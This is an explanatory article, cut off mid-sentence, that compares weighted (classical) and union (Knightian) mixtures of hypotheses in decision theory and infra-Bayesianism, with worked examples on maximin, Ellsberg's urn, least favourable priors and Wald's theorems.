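# Classical and Knightian Mixtures: When to Average Hypotheses and When to Keep Them as a Union

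## What are classical and Knightian mixtures?

Classical and Knightian mixtures are two ways of combining several hypotheses about the world into a single object that an agent can use to make decisions. A classical mixture gives each hypothesis a weight and averages over them. A Knightian mixture pools the hypotheses into one set without weights, and the agent then usually judges an action by how well it does under the least favourable member of the set. Both names come from work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how artificial agents should reason when the world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. The underlying disagreement, over whether ignorance can always be expressed as probabilities, is about a century old and has taken place mostly in economics, statistics and decision theory.

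### Risk and uncertainty

In this literature, an *agent* is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Its *policy* is the rule for what it does after each thing it might observe. If the agent chooses only once and sees nothing beforehand, a policy is an act. A *hypothesis* describes how the world responds to the agent. Complete hypotheses give one probability distribution over outcomes for each policy ("this coin lands heads half the time, whatever anyone bets"). Others are partial and are compatible with a set of distributions. For example, "every second digit of this sequence is 0" fixes half of the digits and leaves the rest open.

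The standard way to handle several hypotheses is Bayesian. The agent starts with a *prior*, a list of weights that sum to one and express how plausible it finds each hypothesis before it sees any evidence. It then calculates the *expected value* of each policy and picks the policy with the highest. The expected value is each outcome's payoff times its probability, summed over all outcomes. For example, a lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 3.

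This procedure needs numerical weights, and the economist Frank Knight argued that such numbers are sometimes unavailable. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for situations whose probabilities somebody can measure or calculate, such as rolls of a die, and "uncertainty" for situations where nobody can. Many economists now call the second kind "ambiguity". *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018), a paper in economic theory, calls an event risky if its probability is known and ambiguous otherwise. Ambiguity differs from low confidence in a probability, because someone who hesitantly puts the chance of rain at 0.5 still has a number to multiply by, while someone with Knightian uncertainty about the rain has none and cannot start the Bayesian calculation.

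*Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024), a study of programming languages for probability, illustrates the contrast with two kinds of urn. The first holds two balls, marked "true" and "false". A program draws a ball and puts it back, so "true" comes up half the time. The second kind holds at least one ball, but the number of balls and their proportions are unknown, and there is no prior over them. The program can draw only once from each urn of this kind and gets a new one for the next draw, so it can't estimate the proportions from repeated draws.

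Each kind of urn gives a way to combine two alternatives *t* and *u*. We draw a ball, then continue with *t* if it is marked "true" and with *u* otherwise. The known urn produces an even average of the two, which is roughly the classical mixture, while the unknown urn produces a range of possibilities without weights, which is roughly the Knightian mixture.

### The two-hypothesis bet

A small example shows that the two operations can lead to different actions. An agent has two hypotheses, A and B, and knows that exactly one is true. It can take a safe act that yields 0.4 in either case. It can bet on A, which yields 1 if A is true and 0 if B is true. Or it can bet on B, which yields 1 if B is true and 0 if A is true.

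| Act | Payoff if A is true | Payoff if B is true | Average, with weight 0.5 on A | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe act | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bet on A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bet on B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose the agent forms a classical mixture with weight 0.5 on each hypothesis. The bet on A is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is more than 0.4, so the agent bets. (The bet on B is worth exactly as much, and nothing in the calculation favours one over the other.)

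Suppose the agent instead forms a Knightian mixture of the same two hypotheses, with no weights. The agent then values each act at the lowest payoff that either hypothesis allows. The bets on A and B are each worth 0 because the other hypothesis might be true, so the agent takes the safe act.

The example assumes the agent must pick one of the three acts and cannot randomize between them. If it could toss a fair coin to decide which bet to place, it would expect 0.5 whichever hypothesis was true, and this fourth option would beat the safe act under either kind of mixture.

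### The general definitions

The hypotheses in the bet are the simplest kind, since each fixes the payoff of every act. The general definitions also have to cover partial hypotheses, which are sets. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) give both definitions in the form used here in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They built what they present as the first working prototype of an infra-Bayesian agent that learns from rewards, and they needed only three constructions to represent all of its beliefs: a single hypothesis without ambiguity, a classical mixture and a Knightian mixture.

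In their notation each hypothesis $i$ is a set $\Psi_i$ of evaluators. An evaluator takes a payoff function $f$, which assigns a reward to every possible course of events, and returns a number. In the simplest case the evaluator is a probability distribution and the number is the expected value of $f$. (Evaluators in the full theory, called a-measures, also carry a scale factor and a constant offset, which come into play once evidence has ruled something out.) The value of $f$ under the whole set is its *lower expectation*, the smallest number that any evaluator in the set returns:

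$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Psi}[f] = \inf_{a \in \Psi} a(f).$$

The symbol "inf" stands for infimum, which for a finite set is the minimum. An agent that picks the policy with the highest lower expectation follows the *maximin* rule. If the set has only one member, the rule reduces to maximising expected value.

The classical mixture with weights $w_i$ is the set

$$\sum_i w_i \Psi_i = \Big\{ \sum_i w_i a_i : a_i \in \Psi_i \Big\}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

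The classical mixture is the set of all weighted averages formed by choosing one evaluator from each hypothesis and averaging them with the given weights. The Knightian mixture is the union $\Psi_1 \cup \Psi_2 \cup \dots$, which uses no weights.

Both definitions become easier to compare when one looks only at the values they produce. Write $h_i(f)$ for the lower expectation of $f$ under hypothesis $i$ alone. Then

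$$\text{classical: } \sum_i w_i\, h_i(f), \qquad\qquad \text{Knightian: } \min_i h_i(f).$$

The Knightian formula holds because the smallest number in a union of sets is the smallest of their separate minima. For the classical formula, the choice of evaluator from one hypothesis does not restrict the choice from another, so the least favourable combination consists of the least favourable evaluator from each. Its value is the weighted sum of the separate minima.

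Suppose one partial hypothesis puts the probability of rain tomorrow between 0.2 and 0.4, another puts it between 0.6 and 0.9, and a ticket pays 1 if it rains. With equal weights, the classical mixture contains every average of a number from the lower range and a number from the upper one, which gives probabilities from 0.4 to 0.65. The ticket is then worth 0.4, the average of 0.2 and 0.6. Under the Knightian mixture it is worth 0.2, the lowest probability in either range. The classical mixture keeps only the ambiguity that was already inside the hypotheses. If each hypothesis is a single distribution, the classical mixture is standard Bayesian averaging, as Aryal and colleagues point out.

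Adding a hypothesis also affects the two formulas very differently. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If a new hypothesis gets weight 0.01 and the old weights shrink in proportion, it can raise or lower the classical value of an act by at most 0.01. Adding a hypothesis to a union can never raise an act's value, and a single addition can lower it from 0.4 to 0. The main task in building a Knightian mixture is therefore deciding which hypotheses to include. That decision also matters in a classical mixture, but a small weight can limit the effect of a doubtful hypothesis.

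### Convex hulls, and why a hull is not an average

The literature on ambiguity mostly uses *credal sets*, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions. A set is closed if it includes its limit points, and convex if it includes every weighted average of any two of its members. A union of hypotheses is usually not convex. In the weather example, the union contains the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 but not their average, 0.5. To turn the union into a credal set, one takes its *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains it, which here is the whole range from 0.2 to 0.9.

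Filling the gap looks like a substantive change, and it seems to bring back the averaging that the union was meant to avoid. For an agent that goes by the worst case it makes no difference at all. Any distribution in the hull has the form $P = \sum_i \alpha_i P_i$, where the $P_i$ come from the original union and the $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and sum to one. Expected value is linear in the distribution, so

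$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[f] \;\ge\; \min_i \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[f].$$

An average is never below the smallest number that goes into it, so the added distributions cannot lower the minimum. The original distributions are all still in the set, so the minimum cannot rise either, and every act keeps the same value.

The same inequality makes the sets manageable on a computer. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) identifies a credal set with its extreme points, the corners that are not averages of other members, since their hull recovers the rest. The prototype agent of Aryal and colleagues stores only the corners that could determine a lower expectation. In the two-hypothesis bet, the set contains infinitely many distributions, but storing its two corners is enough.

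The hull contains every average of the hypotheses without singling any out, and its least favourable member depends on the act being evaluated. A classical mixture is just one of those averages, and it applies the same probabilities to every act. In the two-hypothesis bet, let $p$ be the probability of A. The hull is the full range of $p$ from 0 to 1, and the classical mixture with equal weights is the single point $p = 0.5$. The bet on A is worth $p$, which is lowest at $p = 0$, and the bet on B is worth $1 - p$, which is lowest at $p = 1$. If an agent then put a uniform prior over the values of $p$, it would have a classical mixture again, because the average value of $p$ is 0.5 and the bet on A would again be worth 0.5.

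Another way to see the difference is to ask what happens when the agent holds both bets at once. Together they pay exactly 1 whichever hypothesis is true, so their lower expectation is 1. Separately each has a lower expectation of 0. No single probability distribution can produce these three numbers, because under a single distribution the value of a sum is always the sum of the values. (The coin toss beat the safe act for the same reason. It amounts to holding half of each bet.)

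The union represents what the agent does not know, and maximin is a separate rule for acting on it. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* adopts the economist Truman Bewley's 1986 model, which pairs the same kind of closed convex set with a different rule. Under Bewley's rule, one option is strictly better than another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. The safe act and the bet on A are not comparable under this rule.

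### Where the terms come from

"Knightian mixture" is a recent name for a much older construction. Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty but did not formalize the distinction mathematically. For the mathematics, Aryal and colleagues point to two later books. Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) helped establish the use of sets of probability functions to represent a person's beliefs, and Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) developed the theory of "coherent lower previsions", another name for lower expectations. When Liell-Cock and Staton surveyed the field in 2024, they listed uses of such sets in robust statistics, economics, engineering and machine learning.

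Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy began publishing infra-Bayesianism in a series of online essays in 2020. Their theory already had both operations. It called the union the "infimum" of two hypotheses, defined by the same minimum as above, and used "mixture" only for the weighted kind, as ordinary statistics does. A statistician can sample from a weighted mixture by drawing a hypothesis according to the weights and then drawing an outcome from that hypothesis. There is no such procedure for a union, so "Knightian mixture" is a slightly odd phrase, though convenient for comparing the two. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an overview of a tutorial series, calls the classical kind the "Bayes mixture of environments".

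Infra-Bayesianism mostly added a new setting. Levi and Walley were concerned with how to represent belief and reason from it. Appel and Kosoy wanted an agent that acts repeatedly, revises its set as observations come in, and cannot assume the true environment is among its hypotheses.

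## When do the two mixtures lead to different choices?

In many decisions, an agent makes the same choice whether it averages its hypotheses or keeps them as a union. The simplest case is when one act does at least as well as every alternative under each hypothesis. No alternative can then have a higher weighted average, whatever the weights, so the agent can choose that act without assigning weights.

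Maximin also puts such an act at the top, though other acts may tie with it. Call the act $x$, let $y$ be any alternative, and let $j$ be the hypothesis under which $x$ does worst. Then

$$\min_i h_i(y) \;\le\; h_j(y) \;\le\; h_j(x) = \min_i h_i(x).$$

If $x$ is strictly better than $y$ under $j$, the second inequality is strict and maximin ranks $x$ above $y$. If the two are equally good under $j$, maximin can rank them equally, no matter how much better $x$ is under the other hypotheses.

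For example, let $x$ have value 1 if A is true and 0.2 if B is, and let $y$ have value 0.5 if A is true and 0.2 if B is. With equal weights, $x$ has expected value 0.6 and $y$ has 0.35. The union agent values both at 0.2 and is indifferent, although $x$ is better under A and no worse under B. An averaging agent would be indifferent only if it gave A no weight. In one of their experiments, Aryal and colleagues had their agent break ties uniformly at random, and an agent that did so here would choose $y$ half the time. The agent can easily avoid this by first discarding any act if another does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one, and then applying maximin. With finitely many acts, this never lowers the worst-case value it can guarantee.

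The two mixtures can also agree when no act is best everywhere, but then the agreement depends on the weights. Aryal and colleagues give an example with two slot-machine arms. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Arm 1 is better in some environments, such as when the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. Maximin chooses arm 2 because its lowest possible probability is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. Averaging with a uniform prior over the two ranges also leads to arm 2, whose average probability is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for arm 1. Averaging with a prior concentrated on environments where arm 1 pays more often leads to arm 1 instead.

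### Turning down both sides of a bet

In the two-hypothesis bet, the two agents choose differently whatever weights the averaging agent uses. If it gives A the weight $p$, either $p$ or $1-p$ is at least 0.5, so one of the bets always has a higher expected payoff than the safe act's 0.4. The union agent has no weights and still takes the safe act.

This union represents complete ignorance about A and B, but an agent can be much less ignorant and still turn down both bets. Suppose the agent's set contains only the probabilities of A from $l$ to $u$. The bet on A is then worth $l$, and the bet on B is worth $1-u$. Both are worth less than the safe act's 0.4 when $l$ is below 0.4 and $u$ is above 0.6. An agent with the range 0.35 to 0.65 therefore takes the safe act, while an agent with the range 0.45 to 0.55 values each bet at 0.45 and would place either one. If the safe act paid only 0.1,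 the agent would refuse both bets only if its range ran from below 0.1 to above 0.9.

The same numbers are also the agents' betting prices. A union agent will pay at most $l$ for a ticket worth 1 if A is true. It will sell such a ticket for no less than $u$, because its expected payout could be as high as $u$. At prices between $l$ and $u$, it neither buys nor sells. An averaging agent is willing to either buy or sell at a single price, $p$.

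This caution becomes hard to defend when the range is very wide. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, a survey of alternatives to Bayesian decision theory, describes an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions. An agent that allows every proportion values a bet on black at 0, so it would rather bet on black from an urn known to hold 1 black ball and 99 white ones, where the chance is 0.01. Hill notes that this objection assumes the agent's set must contain everything the evidence leaves open. If the agent uses the range 0.4 to 0.6 instead, it values the unknown urn at 0.4 and this preference disappears, but then someone has to explain where the narrower range came from.

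Refusing both sides can also make the agent miss a sure gain if the offers come separately. Suppose a seller offers the bet on A for 0.4 and later the bet on B for 0.4. A union agent that looks at each offer in isolation declines both, because each could lose 0.4. Buying both would have cost 0.8 and paid 1, for a certain profit of 0.2.

The agent avoids this mistake if it knows that both offers are coming and compares whole policies, because "buy both" has a lower expectation of 0.2, compared with 0 for "buy neither". If it doesn't know about the second offer, it still sees the first as a possible loss of 0.4 that nothing is guaranteed to offset. An averaging agent doesn't need to know about the second offer, because its values for separate bets add up. With $p = 0.5$, it expects to gain 0.1 from each purchase, so it makes both.

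### Hedging and randomisation

Buying both bets guarantees a payoff because exactly one of them pays off, and a fair coin toss between them guarantees an expected 0.5 for the same reason. If the coin selects the bet on A with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $q$ if A is true and $1-q$ if B is true. The lower expectation is the smaller of these two values, which is highest at $q = 0.5$. The union agent therefore strictly prefers the fair toss to either bet, even though the toss always results in one of them.

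An averaging agent never strictly gains this way. It values the toss at

$$q\,p + (1-q)(1-p),$$

which is a weighted average of the values of the two bets and so cannot exceed the larger one. With $p = 0.7$, the bet on A alone is worth 0.7 and a fair toss only 0.5. With $p = 0.5$ the agent is indifferent between the toss and both bets.

The union agent gains from mixing the two bets because they fail under different hypotheses. Mixing doesn't help when two acts do worst under the same hypothesis. In the slot-machine example of Aryal and colleagues, the environment with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 is the worst for both arms. Mixing the arms there gives a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent does better to pull arm 2 every time.

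Economists often treat a taste for hedging as the defining feature of ambiguity aversion. Hill states it as an axiom about two events that cannot both happen. If an agent is indifferent between a bet that pays 1 on the first event and a bet that pays 1 on the second, it should like neither bet more than one that pays 0.5 if either event happens. The new bet halves the prize but pays the same whichever of the two events occurs. When the axiom is applied to A and B, the new bet pays 0.5 for certain. Expected-value maximisers also satisfy the axiom, but they are indifferent between the new bet and the original ones.

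All of this assumes that the coin's result cannot affect which hypothesis is true. Suppose instead that an opponent sees how the coin lands and can then arrange the world so that the selected bet loses. The set of hypotheses has to include this possibility, and under it the toss pays 0 every time. The difference lies in where the minimum is taken:

$$\min_i \big[\tfrac12 f_i + \tfrac12 g_i\big] = 0.5, \qquad\qquad \tfrac12 \min_i f_i + \tfrac12 \min_i g_i = 0.$$

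Here $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the payoffs of the bets on A and B under hypothesis $i$. The left-hand formula applies when the same hypothesis must hold for both results of the toss, and the right-hand one applies when the hypothesis can depend on the result. In the second case, the safe act is again the best choice.

An opponent who knows only the coin's odds is less dangerous than one who also sees the result. One experiment by Aryal and colleagues includes a predictor that reads the probability of each of the agent's actions but does not see the draw. If such a predictor were set up to make the agent lose, and the agent bet on A with probability 0.7, the predictor would make B true and the agent's expected payoff would be 0.3. If the agent used a fair coin instead, its expected payoff would be 0.5 whichever outcome the predictor made true.

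Even without an opponent, the agent needs to trust its coin. If it knows only that the coin selects the bet on A with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the toss guarantees just 0.4, the same as the safe act. The original version of infra-Bayesianism handled this by restricting the agent to deterministic policies. Tossing a coin is then an action that uses an external device, and the agent's hypotheses can allow for the device being biased or for someone else reading the result. Aryal and colleagues instead let their agent choose among randomised policies directly, which in effect gives it a private coin with known odds.

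### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known evidence that people treat ambiguity differently from risk comes from a thought experiment by the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. A person chooses first between a bet on red and a bet on black, then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". Each winning bet pays 1.

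Each possible composition of the urn is one hypothesis, and it fixes the chance of black at some value between 0 and 2/3.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lower expectation | Average, if black and yellow are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose odds they know, and maximin over the union leads to the same choices. An agent that considers black and yellow equally likely is indifferent in both cases. No single probability of black fits both preferences, because the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3.

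The union produces the pattern because the agent evaluates each bet using the urn least favourable to it, which has no black balls for the bet on black and sixty black balls for "red or yellow". But the agent doesn't need to consider such extreme urns. If it were sure that the number of black balls was between 29 and 31, the bet on black would be worth 29/90 against 30/90 for red, and "red or yellow" would be worth 59/90 against 60/90 for "black or yellow". The agent would make the same choices, so we can infer very little from them about how wide a person's set is.

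Ellsberg (1961) used the example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* to challenge the postulates of the statistician Leonard Savage. Anyone who satisfies those postulates behaves as if they had a single probability for each event and maximised expected utility. One of them, the sure-thing principle, says that a preference between two acts must not depend on their payoffs in cases where those payoffs are equal. The bets on red and black both pay 0 if the ball is yellow. If we change that common payoff to 1, they become the other two bets, so a person who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". As Hill explains, maximin violates the sure-thing principle but still ranks every pair of acts. Bewley's rule satisfies the principle but leaves both of these pairs unranked.

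Ellsberg also argued that none of the familiar rules for decisions under uncertainty fitted the pattern, including maximin as people then usually applied it, directly to outcomes. Each of the four bets can win 1 or nothing, so that form of maximin ranks them equally. To get the pattern, an agent has to take the expected value under each composition first, then the minimum across compositions. Infra-Bayesian agents take these steps in the same order, so they can accept ordinary risks whose probabilities they know.

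The statistician Howard Raiffa objected in 1961 by mixing the bets, using a fair coin to choose between them. The first package gives you the bet on red if the coin lands heads and the bet on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. The second gives you black on heads and "red or yellow" on tails. A person with the common preferences likes the first package better however the coin lands. But both packages win with probability 1/2 whatever is in the urn, so it seems odd to prefer one to the other. For the second package, if the chance of black is $\lambda$, the probability of winning is $\tfrac12\lambda + \tfrac12(1-\lambda) = \tfrac12$.

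If maximin is applied before the toss, the packages are equally good, as Raiffa says. This doesn't refute the original preferences, because the coin provides a hedge that the agent lacked when facing each choice on its own. But it does expose a tension, since the agent is indifferent before the toss and, after seeing the coin, would rather have had the first package.

People's actual choices vary more than the standard example suggests. Ellsberg at first relied on informal trials, in which he offered colleagues hypothetical bets and gave them time to reconsider. Some followed Savage's postulates, while others, including Savage himself, violated them and stood by their choices after reflection. A minority preferred the ambiguous bet in both choices, which maximin cannot explain.

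According to Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, researchers have since studied the basic set-up in hundreds of experiments. A preference for known odds is common in them, but it depends heavily on the kind of bet. People tend to avoid ambiguity about fairly likely gains, but often seek it when a gain is unlikely or when they could lose something. Hill gives the example of an urn with ten possible colours instead of two. If the urn is known to hold equal proportions, a bet on one colour wins with probability 0.1. If the proportions are unknown, the same bet is worth 0 under maximin and 0.1 under an equal-weight average. Neither calculation favours the unknown urn, but people tend to choose it. Kocher and colleagues point out that many applications in economics and finance involve unlikely events and losses, for which the standard experiment is a poor guide.

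The size of the effect is also in dispute. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used an urn with ten red balls and twenty that were black or white, and looked for the point at which subjects became indifferent between the risky and ambiguous bets. They found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon. The experiments therefore give good evidence that many people don't behave as if they had one fixed set of probabilities, but much weaker evidence that they follow maximin. Neither finding settles how an artificial agent should choose.

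### Hopeless hypotheses

Early discussions of infra-Bayesianism raised a problem that doesn't arise with Ellsberg's urn. Suppose an agent is about to choose among some bets, but a meteor might come through the ceiling and kill it first, in which case its choice won't matter. Should that possibility affect its decision?

In a classical mixture it has no effect. Add a hypothesis M to the two-hypothesis bet, under which every act pays 0, and give it a weight of 0.05, with 0.475 each for A and B. The safe act falls from 0.4 to 0.38 and each bet falls from 0.5 to 0.475. The agent still bets. In general, if a hypothesis with weight $\varepsilon$ gives every act the same value $c$, the value of an act changes from $v$ to

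$$(1-\varepsilon)\,v + \varepsilon c,$$

and for any $\varepsilon$ below 1 this leaves the ranking as it was. It makes no difference whether $c$ is high or low. A hypothesis under which everything turns out wonderfully drops out of the decision in the same way.

In a union, M sets the minimum for every act. The safe act, both bets and the coin toss are all worth 0, so the agent is indifferent among them and would be just as willing to throw its money away. More generally, adding a hypothesis that gives every act the value $c$ changes a worst-case value from $v$ to $\min(v, c)$. Acts that were worth less than $c$ keep their values, and all acts that were worth more now tie. The added hypothesis therefore has no effect if $c$ is above every act's previous value, and makes all acts tie if $c$ is below them all. For example, with $c = 0.45$, the coin toss drops from 0.5 to 0.45 but still beats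 the safe act.

Adding M is consistent with the earlier result about agreement. An act that is best under all the other hypotheses is also among the best under M, where all acts tie, so maximin still ranks it joint first. However, maximin now ranks every other act joint first too. Discarding dominated acts rules out throwing the money away, but it doesn't settle the choice between the safe act and a bet, because each does better than the other under one of the remaining hypotheses.

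The problem gets worse if the agent can still achieve something under the bad hypothesis. Perhaps it can't stop the meteor but could spend its last day saying goodbye to people. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Plan | No meteor | Meteor | Average, with weight 0.01 on the meteor | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.8 | 0 | 0.792 | 0 |
| Ordinary day with a short call home | 0.7999 | 0.02 | 0.7921 | 0.02 |
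| Whole day of goodbyes | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0995 | 0.05 |

The union agent spends the whole day on goodbyes, and would do so every day as long as a meteor remained in its set. The averaging agent makes the call, because it loses almost nothing by calling if there is no meteor, and otherwise carries on as usual. It would prefer a day of goodbyes to an ordinary day only if it assigned the meteor a probability above about 0.93.

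The agent can avoid this problem by giving such hypotheses a weight instead of including them in the union. This works even when the hypothesis is itself a large set, such as "anything could happen". For every act, that set contains some possibility in which the act yields 0, so every act has a lower expectation of 0 under it. If the set is given a weight of 0.05 beside an ordinary hypothesis, it doesn't affect the choice, just as M didn't. The agent could also change the decision rule. If it measured each act by its shortfall from the best act under the same hypothesis, the original meteor hypothesis wouldn't affect the choice, because no act falls short when all of them yield 0.

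Excluding hypotheses like M is not always enough, because a union can be hopeless even if none of its members is. Suppose the agent has no safe act or coin, and can only bet on A or bet on B. Under each hypothesis one bet is clearly right, but under the union both are worth 0, so the agent has no reason to choose one over the other.

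## Could a single well-chosen prior replace the union?

For a single fixed decision, it is almost right to say that a cautious agent is simply one with a pessimistic prior. If this held in general, a Bayesian could accept that caution is often sensible and still see no need for a union. We could work out the pessimistic prior, give it to the agent, and go back to averaging.

### The least favourable prior

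In the two-hypothesis bet, the agent can guarantee an expected payoff of 0.5 by tossing a private fair coin, and this is the highest lower expectation available. Suppose it averages instead, using a prior that an adversary picks to minimise the agent's expected payoff. If the adversary gives A weight $p$, the agent's best act has an expected payoff of $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. The adversary therefore picks $p = 0.5$, and the agent again expects 0.5. Statisticians call such a prior *least favourable*, because no other prior gives the agent a lower expected payoff when it responds optimally.

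The two numbers match because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, treated a statistical decision as a game of this kind, with the statistician choosing a policy and Nature choosing the hypothesis. Write $V(x,p) = \sum_i p_i\, h_i(x)$ for the expected value of policy $x$ under prior $p$, where each hypothesis is now complete. (A partial hypothesis enters as the collection of its members.) The theorem is

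$$\max_x \min_p V(x,p) \;=\; \min_p \max_x V(x,p).$$

On the left side, the agent chooses a policy before it knows the prior. The worst prior for a given policy puts all its weight on the hypothesis where that policy does worst, so the left side is the maximin value. On the right side, the agent chooses its policy after learning the prior. Knowing the prior can't hurt, so the right side is at least as large as the left. By the theorem, the two sides are equal.

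Chaganty (1986), in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory*, gives conditions for problems with finitely many hypotheses. The agent must be free to randomise among its policies, and the achievable results must have a boundary where the agent can't do better under one hypothesis without doing worse under another. If the agent can reach this boundary, a maximin policy exists. An agent that randomises among finitely many acts meets all these conditions. Problems with infinitely many hypotheses need further conditions, and Wald devoted much of his book to such problems.

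In our example, the two sides of the equation differ if the agent can't randomise. The best worst case is then the safe act's 0.4, but a Bayesian expects at least 0.5 whatever its prior, so no prior makes the safe act optimal.

When the theorem does hold, every maximin policy is optimal for the least favourable prior. Call the common value $v$. No policy can earn more than $v$ on average under that prior. A maximin policy earns at least $v$ under each hypothesis, so it also earns at least $v$ on average.

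The converse is false. With $p = 0.5$ the toss is optimal, but so are the bets on A and on B, either of which may pay nothing. A Bayesian with the least favourable prior is therefore indifferent between the cautious toss and the reckless bets.

### Wald's complete class theorem

The Bayesian case doesn't depend on maximin. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved that, under weak conditions, for any policy there is one that is optimal for some prior and does at least as well under every hypothesis.

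To see why, we can plot each policy as a point, with its value if A is true on the horizontal axis and its value if B is true on the vertical axis. The bet on A is at (1, 0), the bet on B at (0, 1) and the safe act at (0.4, 0.4). The agent can reach any point in the triangle between them by randomising. The undominated policies lie on the upper right edge, which joins the two bets. Since the triangle is convex, a straight line can touch it at any point on that edge without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights of a prior for which the policy at that point is best.

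The safe act is at the lower left corner, and the toss, at (0.5, 0.5), beats it under both hypotheses. If the safe act paid 0.6 instead, it would lie beyond the line between the two bets. It would then be the maximin policy, and a Bayesian would also choose it for any $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

Chaganty includes a version for finitely many hypotheses, in which every undominated policy is optimal for some prior. An agent whose policy isn't optimal for any prior could therefore switch to one that does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. This is a strong argument for averaging, because in a fixed problem, a cautious agent with an undominated policy behaves as some Bayesian could.

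### The prior changes with the menu

The theorems give a prior for each decision problem, so a different problem may need a different prior. Suppose an agent can choose only between the safe act and the bet on A. A maximin agent takes the safe act, because its worst-case value is 0.4 and the bet's is 0. A Bayesian refuses the bet only if $p$, its probability of A, is at most 0.4. Now suppose the choice is between the safe act and the bet on B. A maximin agent again takes the safe act, but a Bayesian refuses this bet only if $1-p$ is at most 0.4, which means that $p$ is at least 0.6. No value of $p$ meets both conditions, so no single prior produces both refusals.

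Flipping a coin to choose between the safe act and just one of the bets doesn't help here, because it lowers the guarantee. The same kind of conflict arises in Ellsberg's urn, where people's two choices require incompatible probabilities of black.

The table gives the least favourable priors for four menus. The agent may randomise in all of them.

| Available acts | Maximin policy | Guaranteed value | Least favourable probability of A |
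|---|---|---|---|
| Safe act, bet on A | Safe act | 0.4 | Any value from 0 to 0.4 |
| Safe act, bet on B | Safe act | 0.4 | Any value from 0.6 to 1 |
| Safe act, both bets | Bet on A with probability 1/2, otherwise on B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe act, both bets, with the prize on A doubled to 2 | Bet on A with probability 1/3, otherwise on B | 2/3 | 1/3 |

These numbers make little sense as beliefs. Doubling the prize for a correct bet on A lowers the probability of A from 1/2 to 1/3, although the agent has learned nothing about A. In the earlier example of the meteor and the day of goodbyes, the least favourable prior assigns probability 1 to the meteor coming, because this limits the agent to 0.05.

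A Bayesian can answer that an agent shouldn't treat the two menus as separate problems. Suppose a fair lottery decides whether the agent will face the bet on A or the bet on B, each against the safe act. Planning to refuse whichever bet comes up yields 0.4, while planning to accept it yields an expected 0.5 under either hypothesis. An agent that applies maximin to whole plans therefore accepts both bets, as does a Bayesian with $p = 0.5$, so the two no longer conflict.

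Alternatively, the larger problem may justify the refusals. Suppose the agent's union includes the possibility that somebody offers the bet on A only when B is true, and the bet on B only when A is true. Any bet the agent accepts might then be sure to lose, so maximin refuses both. A Bayesian who strongly suspects this also refuses both, because they treat the offer of a bet on A as evidence against A. The proof that no prior fits both refusals assumes that being offered a bet is not evidence about whether it will win.

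One prior can replace the union if the agent can list in advance every choice it will face, along with the ways those choices might arise, and solve them all as a single problem. It isn't clear that this would save any work, since finding the least favourable prior and finding the maximin policy are dual forms of the same problem. If a choice comes up that wasn't on the list, an agent that relies on the old prior may also choose recklessly, whereas one that kept the union can apply maximin to the new options.

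### What Gilboa and Schmeidler changed

Economists often defend expected utility with a representation theorem, which shows that an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, exactly when the agent ranks acts as if it were maximising expected utility under one prior. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) proves a theorem of this kind for maximin over a set of priors. The paper appeared in a journal in 1989 and became the standard reference for the rule.

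They weakened the *independence* axiom. Suppose an agent prefers $f$ to $g$, and we mix each with a third act $h$ in the same proportion. Independence requires the agent to prefer the mixture containing $f$. The reasoning is that $h$ is in both mixtures, so it shouldn't affect the comparison.

A union agent breaks this rule in the two-hypothesis bet. It prefers the safe act to the bet on A. When each is mixed half and half with the bet on B, the mixture with the safe act pays 0.2 if A is true and 0.7 if B is true, so its worst case is 0.2. The mixture with the bet on A pays 0.5 either way. The agent now prefers the mixture with the bet on A, because the bet on B hedges the bet on A but not the safe act.

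Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only when $h$ is a constant act, one that gives the same result whichever hypothesis is true. They call this *certainty-independence*. A constant $c$ can't hedge anything, since

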